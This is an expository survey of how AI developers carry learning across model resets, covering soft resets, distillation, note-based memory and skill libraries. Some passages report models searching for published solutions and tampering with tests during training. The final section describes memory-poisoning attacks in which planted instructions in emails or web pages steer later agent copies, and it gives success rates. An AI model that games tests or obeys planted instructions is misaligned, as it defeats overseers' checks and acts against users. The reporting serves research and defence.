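Developers sometimes restart a model from a clean checkpoint because it has stopped improving, and the new model ends up better than the old one ever was. In this procedure, called a soft reset, they discard the old weights but train the new model on the old model's best work. The formula for reset intervals doesn't account for this gain, because it treats forgetting as a loss that consolidation can at best prevent.

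### How a soft reset works

A soft reset has four steps:

1. The developers pause reinforcement learning, usually because scores have stalled or the run has become unstable.
2. They collect solutions written by the model they are replacing and filter them, for example by keeping only those with correct answers.
3. They fine-tune a clean checkpoint, usually one from before the reinforcement learning began, on these solutions.
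4. They resume reinforcement learning from the result.

The third step is a form of distillation in which the old model writes solutions and the new model imitates them (in on-policy distillation, the new model would write them). No weights pass between the models, so a fault in the old weights can reach the new model only through the solutions.

Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, used soft resets to train BFS-Prover-V2. This model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It proposes one step at a time, called a tactic, and Lean either applies it or returns an error. In each round of training, the system runs about ten million proof searches on about three million problems. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the steps of the proofs it found.

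They leave out many of those steps. They score each tactic by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and discard both extremes. The model has already learned the least surprising tactics. The most surprising ones are rarely brilliant and often needlessly complicated, such as a powerful command with many unnecessary settings used on a simple problem.

When progress stalls, Xin and colleagues have the current prover solve every past problem again. The prover is now more capable, so its proofs are often shorter and more direct than its earlier ones. The researchers filter these new proofs much more strictly, throw away all the earlier training data, and train a fresh model on the proofs that pass. They train it for three passes through the data at four times the usual peak learning rate.

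The fresh model at first scores lower than the old one on miniF2F, a set of high-school-level competition problems, but passes the old model's peak after more rounds of training. The final version with 7 billion weights solved 82.4% of the test problems, compared with 73.0% for its predecessor of the same size. That gain can't all be attributed to the resets, because the new prover also had the filter and many more rounds of training. The best result, 95.1%, came from a larger prover working with a separate model that planned the proofs.

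*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes the same procedure under the name self-distillation. The company trained a reasoning model without outputs from other companies' models, so reinforcement learning had to start from a checkpoint that had not been trained on worked reasoning and continue for thousands of steps. For each soft reset, the developers selected successful traces (the worked solutions a model writes) that the model had already produced during reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned a clean checkpoint on about a million of them.

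The reinforcement learning stage also filters problems, to concentrate training on those of medium difficulty. The software first runs 16 attempts at each problem and drops the problem unless 5% to 80% of them succeed. For the remaining problems, it runs the full 128 attempts and trains only on those with a success rate between 10% and 80%. The model learns very little from comparing attempts when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail.

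In Microsoft AI's plot of its science and mathematics run, scores drop suddenly when training collapses and climb again after a soft reset. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but it also drew on two other specialists and a final round of training, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. Soft resets also let the company switch to a better base model by fine-tuning it on the old traces and continuing from there. A firm could upgrade its master in the same way without discarding what its copies had learned.

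### Numerical mismatch

One reason to restart is that small arithmetic errors build up in the weights. Large-scale reinforcement learning usually uses one program, the inference engine, to run the model and write solutions, and another, the learner, to adjust the weights. The two programs do the same calculations in different ways for speed, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their weights are identical.

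The training algorithm depends on comparing these probabilities. For each token it calculates

r = (probability under the current weights) / (probability when the model wrote the token)

The learner supplies the numerator of the ratio, and the inference engine supplies the denominator. The ratio is meant to measure how much training has changed the model since it wrote the solution, but it also includes any mismatch between the probabilities the two programs compute from the same weights. Suppose the inference engine gives a rare token a probability of 0.0010 and the learner, with the same weights, gives it 0.0012. The ratio is 1.2, and the algorithm proceeds as if training had made the token 20% more likely.

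Most such errors are tiny, but a solution can run to 128,000 tokens and a training run contains many solutions. Microsoft AI found that the errors sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. It reduced them by using the same number format in both programs and by making the learner reuse some of the inference engine's choices. It also capped the ratio r at 50, because the usual limits don't apply in every case and extreme values had caused sudden, destructive updates. As the software improved, fewer runs collapsed and the company needed fewer resets.

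Restoring a recent checkpoint from the same run often didn't work, because the weights were already damaged many steps before the scores fell. A soft reset avoids this by starting from weights that were never part of the run. Similarly, if a firm's customer-service copy suddenly starts misleading people, restoring last week's weights may bring back the beginnings of the problem.

### A model that has stopped exploring

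BFS-Prover-V2 learns by imitating successful proofs and never calculates this ratio, so numerical mismatch can't explain why soft resets help it. Xin and colleagues think that the prover gets very good at certain kinds of proof and stops trying others, including those that harder problems need.

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

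H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A model evenly split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it favours one of them by 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06, and if it is certain, the entropy is zero. Reinforcement learning makes successful choices more likely, so entropy tends to fall. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, and if that solution fails, it has no better attempt to learn from.

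A fresh model trained on a small set of good proofs keeps much of the old model's skill but is less likely to repeat its style. That would explain both the drop and the recovery, since the new model has lost some reliable habits but can find proofs the old one would never have tried.

Developers can also control entropy without a reset. Microsoft AI sets a target of 0.3 per token, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. When entropy falls below the target, the software lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. During a soft reset, the company also uses dropout, which randomly switches off 15% of certain signals in the network. This raises entropy and improves the reinforcement learning that follows.

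The evidence that resets restore exploration is suggestive but not conclusive. The published graph for BFS-Prover-V2 follows a single line of training, so it doesn't show how far the old model would have got with the same extra work and new data. A change in the training method may account for part of the gain. In *Reap* (2026), which describes another theorem prover, progress slowed, then picked up when the developers replaced passes over the whole problem collection with a sequence of small updates and changed how they selected proof attempts.

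### Which solutions to keep

Microsoft AI found that it is a poor idea to train a reset copy's replacement on everything the old copy wrote. When it included traces from very early checkpoints, the new model was noticeably worse and needed many steps of reinforcement learning to recover, presumably because it had learned behaviors that the old model no longer had.

Models trained only on traces from the final checkpoint did worse once reinforcement learning resumed than models trained on traces from several strong checkpoints. The company suggests that the mixed traces are more varied and so leave the new model with more to explore. For the same reason, adding traces for new problems helped more than adding solutions to the same ones. Beyond about a million traces, extra data brought little improvement and risked narrowing the model again.

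The two projects disagree about which data to retrain on. *BFS-Prover* (2025) describes a first version of the Lean prover that retrained a base model on the full archive of proofs from every round. The second version uses only new proofs from the current best prover, and it favours short ones. Microsoft AI got weaker results when the traces came from a single checkpoint, and selecting traces at random worked better than choosing the shortest. The tasks may explain the difference. A short Lean proof is as valid as a long one, whereas a short reasoning trace may leave out doubts and checks that the new model needs to learn. The Lean prover also samples its tactics with a lot of randomness, so one checkpoint can produce fairly varied proofs.

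These filters could drop rare lessons. The imaginary coding copy may have discovered the fault in the nightly backups in its first month, in which case a filter that keeps only recent work would drop the lesson. A filter that removes surprising steps might drop it even if it were new. Solving the old problems again is a partial remedy, because it keeps the early problems while replacing the early solutions. A tax firm could do this with past returns whose correct figures it knows, but a customer-service firm can't repeat last spring's conversations with the same customers.

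### Earlier cases

Researchers were resetting models to earlier weights well before these projects. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how it trained in a league of agents, where the main agents learned to beat everyone and "exploiters" looked for weaknesses. All of them started from weights trained to imitate human players, called supervised parameters. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as opponents for the others, and some agents then returned to the supervised parameters.

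| Agent | When the system saves a frozen copy | Reset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| League exploiter | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |
| Main exploiter | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |

An exploiter that was reset to the checkpoint lost everything it had learned. A frozen copy preserved what it had discovered, and the main agents could practise against that copy until they had fixed the weakness. The reset exploiter could then look for a different weakness.

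The practice of restarting language models from a clean checkpoint goes back at least to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model write out its reasoning on a set of questions, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and fine-tuned the original model on it. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next round of reasoning. They restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general skill. With this method, a model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been fine-tuned to answer directly.

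*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning the base model afresh in every round with continuing from the previous round's model, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models. The two approaches did about equally well on APPS, the coding problems used for training, but starting afresh did much better on HumanEval, a separate coding test. This is only one model and one pair of tests, though it is a more direct comparison than the later projects offer. It suggests that a copy which trains continually on its own work may lose abilities without the loss showing in its everyday results.

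Singh and colleagues also found that better solutions helped more than additional ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions from the original model. But returning to the base model didn't entirely prevent overfitting. A second round on the coding problems, of which there were only 2,342, made the results worse.

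DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar step in 2025 for its reasoning model R1. The company filtered the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned its base model on those outputs and other data, and then resumed reinforcement learning.

### Skill and values

These cases make discarding a copy's weights look like much less of a loss, provided that its learning survives as data. A reset can even raise the maximum skill a copy can reach, which the formula for reset intervals assumes is fixed. But all these systems worked on tasks whose results could be checked, for example by Lean, a known answer, a set of tests or the outcome of a game. The imaginary firm's coding copy has a similar check, since it can keep the changes that pass the tests, but its customer-service copy has no check that reliable. If the firm selected conversations that ended quickly with a satisfied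 customer, it would keep many in which the copy gave refunds it shouldn't have.

The gains are also gains in skill. Singh and colleagues use "drift" to mean the weights moving away from the base model, which they want to limit so that other skills survive. They didn't test whether the model's goals had changed. Microsoft AI tested its finished model for safety, but only after further training aimed partly at making it safer, so the results are weak evidence about what the soft resets passed on.

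A soft reset gives developers a chance to remove bad behaviour, because they can read the solutions before the new model learns from them. Microsoft AI can reject traces that show known forms of cheating. In its coding tasks, it has caught models searching the internet or a project's history for the published solution and tampering with the tests, all of which leave evidence in the trace.

Checking the answers is a much weaker safeguard. Microsoft AI found that including traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only successful ones. The new model was evidently learning a way of reasoning as well as a set of right answers, and filtering by answer alone doesn't control what else it imitates. Some traits can pass from one model to another even through data that seems unrelated to them.

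## Carrying experience across resets in notes and skill libraries

If AI copies write down what they learn, a firm can reset their weights and keep that experience without training a model on it. How much skill the notes restore depends largely on their quality, and models have only recently become good at writing them.

### Handing over at a context reset

The simplest case is a single long job that outgrows the context window. In a 2026 account of how Claude builds complete applications, Anthropic compares compaction, in which the same session continues from a summary, with a context reset, in which a fresh agent reads a handoff file describing the state of the work and the next steps.

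Anthropic's developers used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would start wrapping up a job too early as it neared what it treated as the end of its context window, a behavior they call "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't fix this because the session continued without a clean start. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, so the developers removed the resets and ran each build as one session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the old resets as dead weight and warns that such leftovers can hold back a better model.

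The resets had made the software more complicated, used extra tokens and slowed every run. They also worked only if the handoff file contained enough for the next agent to continue. If the coding copy has tried three repairs and ruled out two, but its file mentions only the third, a fresh agent may well spend an hour retrying the other two.

Compaction can lose the same details, though newer models are better at choosing what to keep. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its allowance for compaction, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, though part of that improvement surely comes from better searching. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes software that reduces the risk of losing details by saving a complete log of the session outside the context window, where the model can return to any part of it. The model can then recover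 a detail missing from the summary if something prompts it to look.

Anthropic dropped resets because the model could finish long jobs without them. A firm could still have reason to reset such a model's context to improve its behavior, since a fresh agent in Vaid's experiments was much less likely to continue a cheating habit.

### The life of a note

An external memory needs upkeep because it has many readers over months, whereas a handoff file has one reader and is useful for one job. Suppose that in early March the tax copy enters $4,310 of dividends from a form from a brokerage called Alder. An accountant changes the figure to $4,180 because Alder has since issued a corrected form.

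| Step | What happens to the tax copy's note |
|---|---|
| Record | The software saves the copy's figure, the accountant's correction and both forms. |
| Extract | A model compares them and writes: "When a client has an Alder account, check for a corrected form before entering dividends." |
| Store | The software saves the note with its date, a link to the return and a question that a later copy might ask: "Are Alder's dividend figures final?" |
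| Retrieve | Two weeks later, after a reset, a fresh copy starts on another Alder client, searches the memory and finds the note. |
| Apply | The fresh copy looks for a corrected form, finds one and uses the new figure. |
| Revise | The copy marks the note as helpful. When a second brokerage also corrects its forms, the software adds that brokerage to the note. |
| Delete | The next year, Alder waits until its figures are final. The check now wastes time, so an accountant removes the note. |

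Extracting the lesson from experience is hard. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay which argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, points out that the model has to judge what it knows that a fresh instance doesn't, and then write it in as few tokens as possible. Older models were bad at judging this. Anthropic reports that after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical notes about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges. Opus 4.6 is also a better player, so not all of the difference is due to its notes. The comparison is cleaner in another search test, where a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%.

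Retrieval matters because notes that stay in the context window eventually fill it. In the essay's example, a model with 500,000 tokens to spare does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. It runs out of room after 50 days, much as the emulation in Armstrong's scheme ran out of time to read its library. The essay proposes keeping only short reminders in the window and leaving detailed documentation on disk, where the model can look it up.

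Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested nearly the whole cycle on 97 banking tasks. In each task, an agent serves a simulated customer and must find the bank's rules among about 700 documents. The agent attempts every task four times, each time in a new conversation. It may write notes only after a conversation ends, so that a confident mistake halfway through doesn't enter the memory. Each note has the form "when this happens, do that".

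Without a memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With notes, it succeeded in 10.3% when told only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when also given the correct actions after each failure. Notes with corrections also helped Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, which rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The notes weren't fully dependable, since Mistral Large repeated only 65% of its successes on the next attempt, even with corrections.

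Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and their agents faced the same 97 tasks repeatedly. Their result is good evidence that notes help when a situation recurs, as Alder's corrected forms do, but weaker evidence that they help in new ones.

An operator who skips the last two steps of the cycle can get worse results than with no memory. *GRASP* (2026) compares several methods of learning skills for medical tasks. As entries accumulated, two of the methods scored lower than using no skills at all.

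### Measuring what survives a weight reset

For a copy with external memory, a firm can measure retained skill, the s in the formula for reset intervals, from three scores:

s = (N − F) / (O − F)

where O is the old copy's score, F is a fresh copy's score without the notes, and N is a fresh copy's score with them. If the old tax copy got 90% of fields right, a fresh one gets 60% and a fresh one with the notes gets 81%, then s = 21/30, or 0.7.

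If the old copy's weights have not changed, a fresh copy with its notes is the same system, and s is 1. The weights of Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed frozen throughout the banking tests, so a weight reset would have erased none of their gains.

For a copy like Cursor's, which learns in its weights, s could be close to zero even with a large memory if the notes contain little of what it learned. Experiments with frozen weights can't show whether this is the case, but they measure how much skill a firm can build up in a form that a weight reset doesn't erase.

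### Stored programs and stored lessons

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an early skill library for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent used GPT-4 and worked in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to what the agent can already do.
2. The software retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library, and GPT-4 writes a new program that may use them.
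3. The software runs the program and returns any errors and messages from the game. GPT-4 then revises the program, for up to four rounds.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the program completed the task.
5. If it did, the software stores the program under a short description.

To find relevant programs, the software compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings.

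Wang and colleagues then tested something close to a reset by putting the agent in a new world with no possessions and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, the agent completed all twelve attempts and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 and failed once. AutoGPT, a separate agent program, failed every attempt on its own but completed four of twelve with the library. The library files were evidently enough to preserve the skill, though three attempts per task is a small sample.

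Voyager's library holds only procedures that a program can carry out. For other work, an agent can store lessons in words. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges each of its own attempts as a success or a failure, then extracts strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning itself. Before the next task, the software finds the most similar past experiences and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. The design has no step for revising or deleting lessons.

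With this memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On repairs to real software, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4. The agents also took fewer steps, mostly because they reached correct solutions sooner. These gains would survive a weight reset, but they are modest. Even the largest, 8.3 points, was only about a seventh of what the model needed to reach a perfect score.

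Recording failures as well as successes helped. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. An agent can apparently still learn when a fair number of its attempts are mislabelled, at least on websites.

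### Keeping a large memory usable

A memory that only grows eventually needs condensing, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that having a model rewrite it can destroy it. In one run, the system was scoring 66.7% with a memory of 18,282 tokens. At the next rewrite, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It is a sudden version of the decline in repeatedly rewritten notes that *Always-On Agents* describes.

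Their own method stores memory as a list of short items and never rewrites the whole list. Each item has an identifier and two counters, one for how often it has helped and one for how often it has done harm. A model works in three roles. The Generator attempts the task and marks which items were useful or misleading, the Reflector works out what went right or wrong, and the Curator writes a few new items or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the list, and a separate check removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. A bad update can therefore damage only a few items, and a person can delete any one of them.

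With this memory, DeepSeek-V3.1's score rose from 42.4% to 59.5% on AppWorld, a test where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The model had no correct answers to learn from, only evidence such as whether its code ran. This gain is much larger than ReasoningBank's, although the tests and models differ.

The memory did worse where such evidence was missing. On a test of labelling entries in financial documents, the same model scored 70.7% without a memory, 76.7% with one when the Reflector had the correct answers, and 67.3% with one when it didn't. ReasoningBank tolerated an unreliable judge, but that may not hold for work like tax returns. Accountants can supply the right answers for the tax copy, but a customer-service copy may have only the customer's mood as feedback.

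Even a well-kept list takes up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format for instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file and, optionally, other documents and programs. The agent always sees the name and description of every skill. If one looks relevant, the agent reads SKILL.md, and it opens the other documents only if the task calls for them. It can also run a program in the folder without reading its code, so only the output takes up space.

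Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF files, which keeps the instructions for filling in forms in a separate document and includes a program that lists a form's fields. The imaginary tax copy could have a skill for each state's returns and read only the one it needed. The skills would survive a weight reset, and other companies' models can use them because Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. People write most skills for now, but Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually write, edit and test their own.

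### Human-written and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 tasks in fields from cybersecurity to finance. People had written the skills for that kind of work, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's answer. Across 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

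Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while the longest and most exhaustive ones added less than one. Tasks that came with four or more skills gained about half as much as tasks with fewer. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the average result, for instance by prescribing an elaborate procedure where the model's usual approach was better. A firm that has each copy write down everything it knows before a reset would probably get long, exhaustive skills, the kind that helped least.

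Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills and then attempt the tasks with only those. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some put so much effort into writing skills that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. In the formula for retained skill, notes like these would make s negative. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

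This finding is less discouraging for resets than it seems, because the agents wrote their skills before attempting the tasks. They could draw only on general knowledge that a fresh copy would also have, whereas a copy that has worked for six months has experience to record. *Skill∞* (2026) gives a more hopeful result with a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically over repeated rounds.

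| Skills available on SkillsBench | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Self-written, without further improvement | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Automatically improved by *Skill∞* | 60.7% |

The automatically improved skills beat the human-written ones overall, though not in every field. A firm could likewise test a draft skill by giving it to a fresh copy and comparing that copy's work with that of a fresh copy without the skill, then keep the skill only if it helps. This comparison measures N and F directly, so it also shows how much learning the reset will preserve.

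### When a different model reads the notes

A firm that resets its copies will often move to a newer master at the same time, and the new model then inherits notes that another model wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model turned 48 invented histories into memories, and both models then answered 160 questions about each history. Goyal and Ray define

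retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance)

A value of 0.8 means that the inherited memory works 80% as well as one the new model would have written for itself.

The result depended on the form of the memory. When the models wrote notes freely, the swap raised accuracy by 9.91 points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. When they had to fill in fixed records, each listing, for example, a project, the word "deadline" and a date, accuracy barely changed. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary facts and Llama's 64.5%, so whether a model gains or loses from the swap probably depends on which of the two writes better notes. Most errors with free notes came from facts the writer had left out. A tax firm could reduce this risk by keeping clients' details in fixed records and using free notes for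 everything else.

Larger models can use each other's notes too. Tablan and colleagues had Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each read the memories the other had built in the banking tests.

| Model | No memory | Own memory, last of four attempts | The other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large gained about 130% as much from Sonnet's notes as from its own, while Sonnet gained only about 27% as much from Mistral's notes as from its own. The main reason is that Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved unaided, while Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet never solved unaided. With the other's notes, each model succeeded in a little under a third of its attempts at those tasks. Upgrading to a stronger master is the less favourable direction, because the old notes come from a weaker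 model, but Sonnet still gained from Mistral's notes.

Other tests of upgrades also suggest that a newer model can benefit from experience stored by an older one. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026), libraries built by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the accuracy of the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on all five tasks, by 10.7 to 32.8 points. *MIGRO* (2026) passed one memory along a series of Qwen models. Each model did better with the memory than without it, and the memory kept growing after it was handed over.

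Inherited memory helps less when the new model can already do the work. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave several models a memory built by a mid-sized model. Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points on retail customer service but only one point on airline customer service, where it was already scoring about 90. Inherited memory can also lower performance. *SEAR* (2026) found that inherited skill libraries added 8 to 10 points on robot tasks overall, but GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 46.9% to 42.4%.

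Whether a model should prefer its own notes is less clear. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents gained from other models' memories but more from their own. In *GRASP*, gpt-oss-120b did better on new kinds of task with GPT-5.4's skills than with its own (77.8% compared with 56.3%), but worse on familiar kinds (76.0% compared with 88.8%). Its own library may have fitted the familiar tasks too closely. Combining several models' experience could be the best option. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' work reached 73.1%, while skills from a single model reached 36.0% to 59.4%.

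Moving a skill to a different job can do more harm than moving it to a different model. In the same study, a skill for handling PDF files improved results in one professional role but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another. One role needed the files for executive summaries and the other for data analysis. The imaginary firm therefore shouldn't simply pool the notes of its tax, coding and customer-service copies, even though all three start from the same master. Letting a copy edit what it inherits would help. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent was given the memory of another user whose tasks had little in common with its own. Once the agent could update that memory, it did about as well as an agent that had built one from scratch.

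Notes that omit something important are hard to repair. Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite inherited notes without the original histories, and the new model did not reach 90% of the performance it had with its own notes in any of 48 cases. When the rewriting model could also use the histories, the new model reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one of the two directions. The tax firm should therefore save the returns and the accountants' corrections along with the notes, so that a new master can write its own notes from those records.

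## What can be checked in a readable memory and what cannot

Saved records also let the firm check its notes. An accountant who doubts the rule about Alder's dividends can open the return it came from and decide whether the rule still holds. Nobody can do this with a lesson stored in the weights. But a readable memory can grow too large for anyone to read, and a copy can behave badly even if every note in its memory looks harmless.

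### Checking a million entries

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Using agent memory* describes a store of text files that allows most of the useful checks. A person can read, edit or delete any file. Each time a file changes, the software saves a new version and records which session made the change. A store holds at most 2,000 files and a session can use up to eight stores, so one copy can use at most 16,000 files. A company with thousands of copies could still accumulate millions of entries. The table's estimates for a memory that large come mostly from arithmetic rather than tests.

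| Check | With a million entries |
|---|---|
| Read each entry | About eight years of full-time work for a person at a minute each, but practical for a model |
| Trace an entry's source | A quick lookup if the software recorded the source when it saved the entry |
| Test a copy with and without an entry | Practical for the whole memory or large parts of it, but not for every entry |
| Delete an entry | Easy for the entry itself, hard for everything derived from it |
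| Roll back to an earlier version | Easy if the operator knows which version to restore |

Even a model that reads every entry can miss a problem. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) studies attacks in which each entry is harmless alone, but several together make an agent more likely to comply with a harmful request. A million entries form about 500 billion pairs, so checking every combination isn't feasible.

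Tracing depends on what the software records. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording when each entry was created, what evidence supported it and whether later observations replaced it. It also recommends recording which entries the software retrieved for each task and what the agent did next. An operator can then list every task that a bad entry might have affected, though it is harder to show that the entry changed what the agent did. *Always-On Agents* warns that if nobody recorded the sources at the start, an operator can see only what the memory holds now, which makes both auditing and rollback harder.

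An operator can find the one entry behind a bad habit by giving half the memory to one fresh copy and half to another, keeping the half that produces the habit, and repeating. Twenty rounds are enough to search a million entries, so the operator doesn't have to test each entry in its own copy. But if the habit needs two entries and they land in different halves, neither copy will show it.

### Deleting and rolling back

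Deleting an entry often leaves its content behind, because memory systems may store the same information in a conversation, an extracted fact and a summary. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests to forget in 50 long dialogues and found that the deleted information could still be retrieved. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record had no effect because its content survived in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached text.

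Good records of provenance (where each piece of information came from) largely solved this problem by letting the software recompute only what had come from the deleted record. The result matched a full reset but took 133 tokens of recomputation instead of 1,235. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies a similar idea to skills and other stored work, which the software must withdraw and repair when their source changes. For example, if the tax copy has built the Alder check into a skill for brokerage forms, deleting the original note won't stop the check.

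The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such leftovers from behavioural residue, which continues to influence an agent's decisions. Searching the memory for the deleted words may not find this residue.

Rolling back the whole memory avoids having to search it for leftovers. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every write and can restore any snapshot exactly. But when a request described the desired state in ordinary language, the software picked the right snapshot only 20.5% of the time on one benchmark and 33.4% on another.

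Telling a model to ignore later entries is a poor substitute for rolling back its memory. On questions about the earlier state, three small models scored between 13.5 and 20.6 out of 100 when they could see the full history, and between 31.3 and 38.5 after a rollback.

Saving a full copy of the memory at every write also takes a lot of storage as the memory grows. A memory that grew to a million entries one at a time would need about 500 billion saved entries, unless the software stored only the changes. Anthropic guarantees to keep older versions for only 30 days, although it keeps recent versions of each file for longer. A firm that finds a bad entry after six months may therefore need its own backup. Rolling back that far would also remove six months of good notes, which is the same problem a weight reset has.

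### The saxophone objection

These checks are of limited use if notes can't hold what a copy has learned. In his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a student who has never played the saxophone trying it once and leaving notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries the instrument and adds more. However long this goes on, no student will play well on the first try, because the skill has to build up in somebody's brain. Patel thinks the same applies to many skills that AI systems will need at work.

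*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that people depend on long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind and read slowly. A model can hold a million tokens in its context and read thousands of times faster than a person, so looking something up is more like remembering it. On this view, notes give a copy what it needs to know about its workplace, and general ability improves with each new model, which inherits the notes.

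One commenter objected that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans that way. The essay's author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and the next instance would play better. Both could be right, since the next instance could improve and still play far worse than the best humans.

The measured results support the essay where the model lacks only knowledge, as in the games with hidden rules. But in the banking tests by Tablan and colleagues, giving Claude Sonnet 5's notes to Mistral Large closed only about half the gap between Mistral with no memory and Sonnet with its own notes. The rest presumably depended on abilities in Sonnet's weights. A fresh copy is in a similar position to Mistral if its predecessor's weights had been trained on the job.

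Unlike Patel's saxophone students, who can leave only text, an AI copy can also leave a working program, like those in Voyager's Minecraft library. This helps only when a program can do the work, and it is hard to see how anyone could write down most of what OpenAI Five learned from playing the equivalent of thousands of years of Dota 2.

### Planted entries

An agent that reads emails or web pages may save an outsider's instruction as if it were a lesson. Every later copy that uses the memory can then retrieve that instruction, even if the operator has reset the weights.

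Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoryDojo* with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. The agent worked through a series of tasks in banking, travel, office work or workplace chat, starting each with a fresh context. The researchers planted one text in something the agent read during the first task. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. After another model had refined the text for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

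Graphiti, one of the five systems, stored the planted text in nearly every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In all five systems, planted content spread to new entries or to entries that had been clean, so deleting the original would not remove all of it.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks under any system. But a run averaged about 22 tasks, and under the worst system the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

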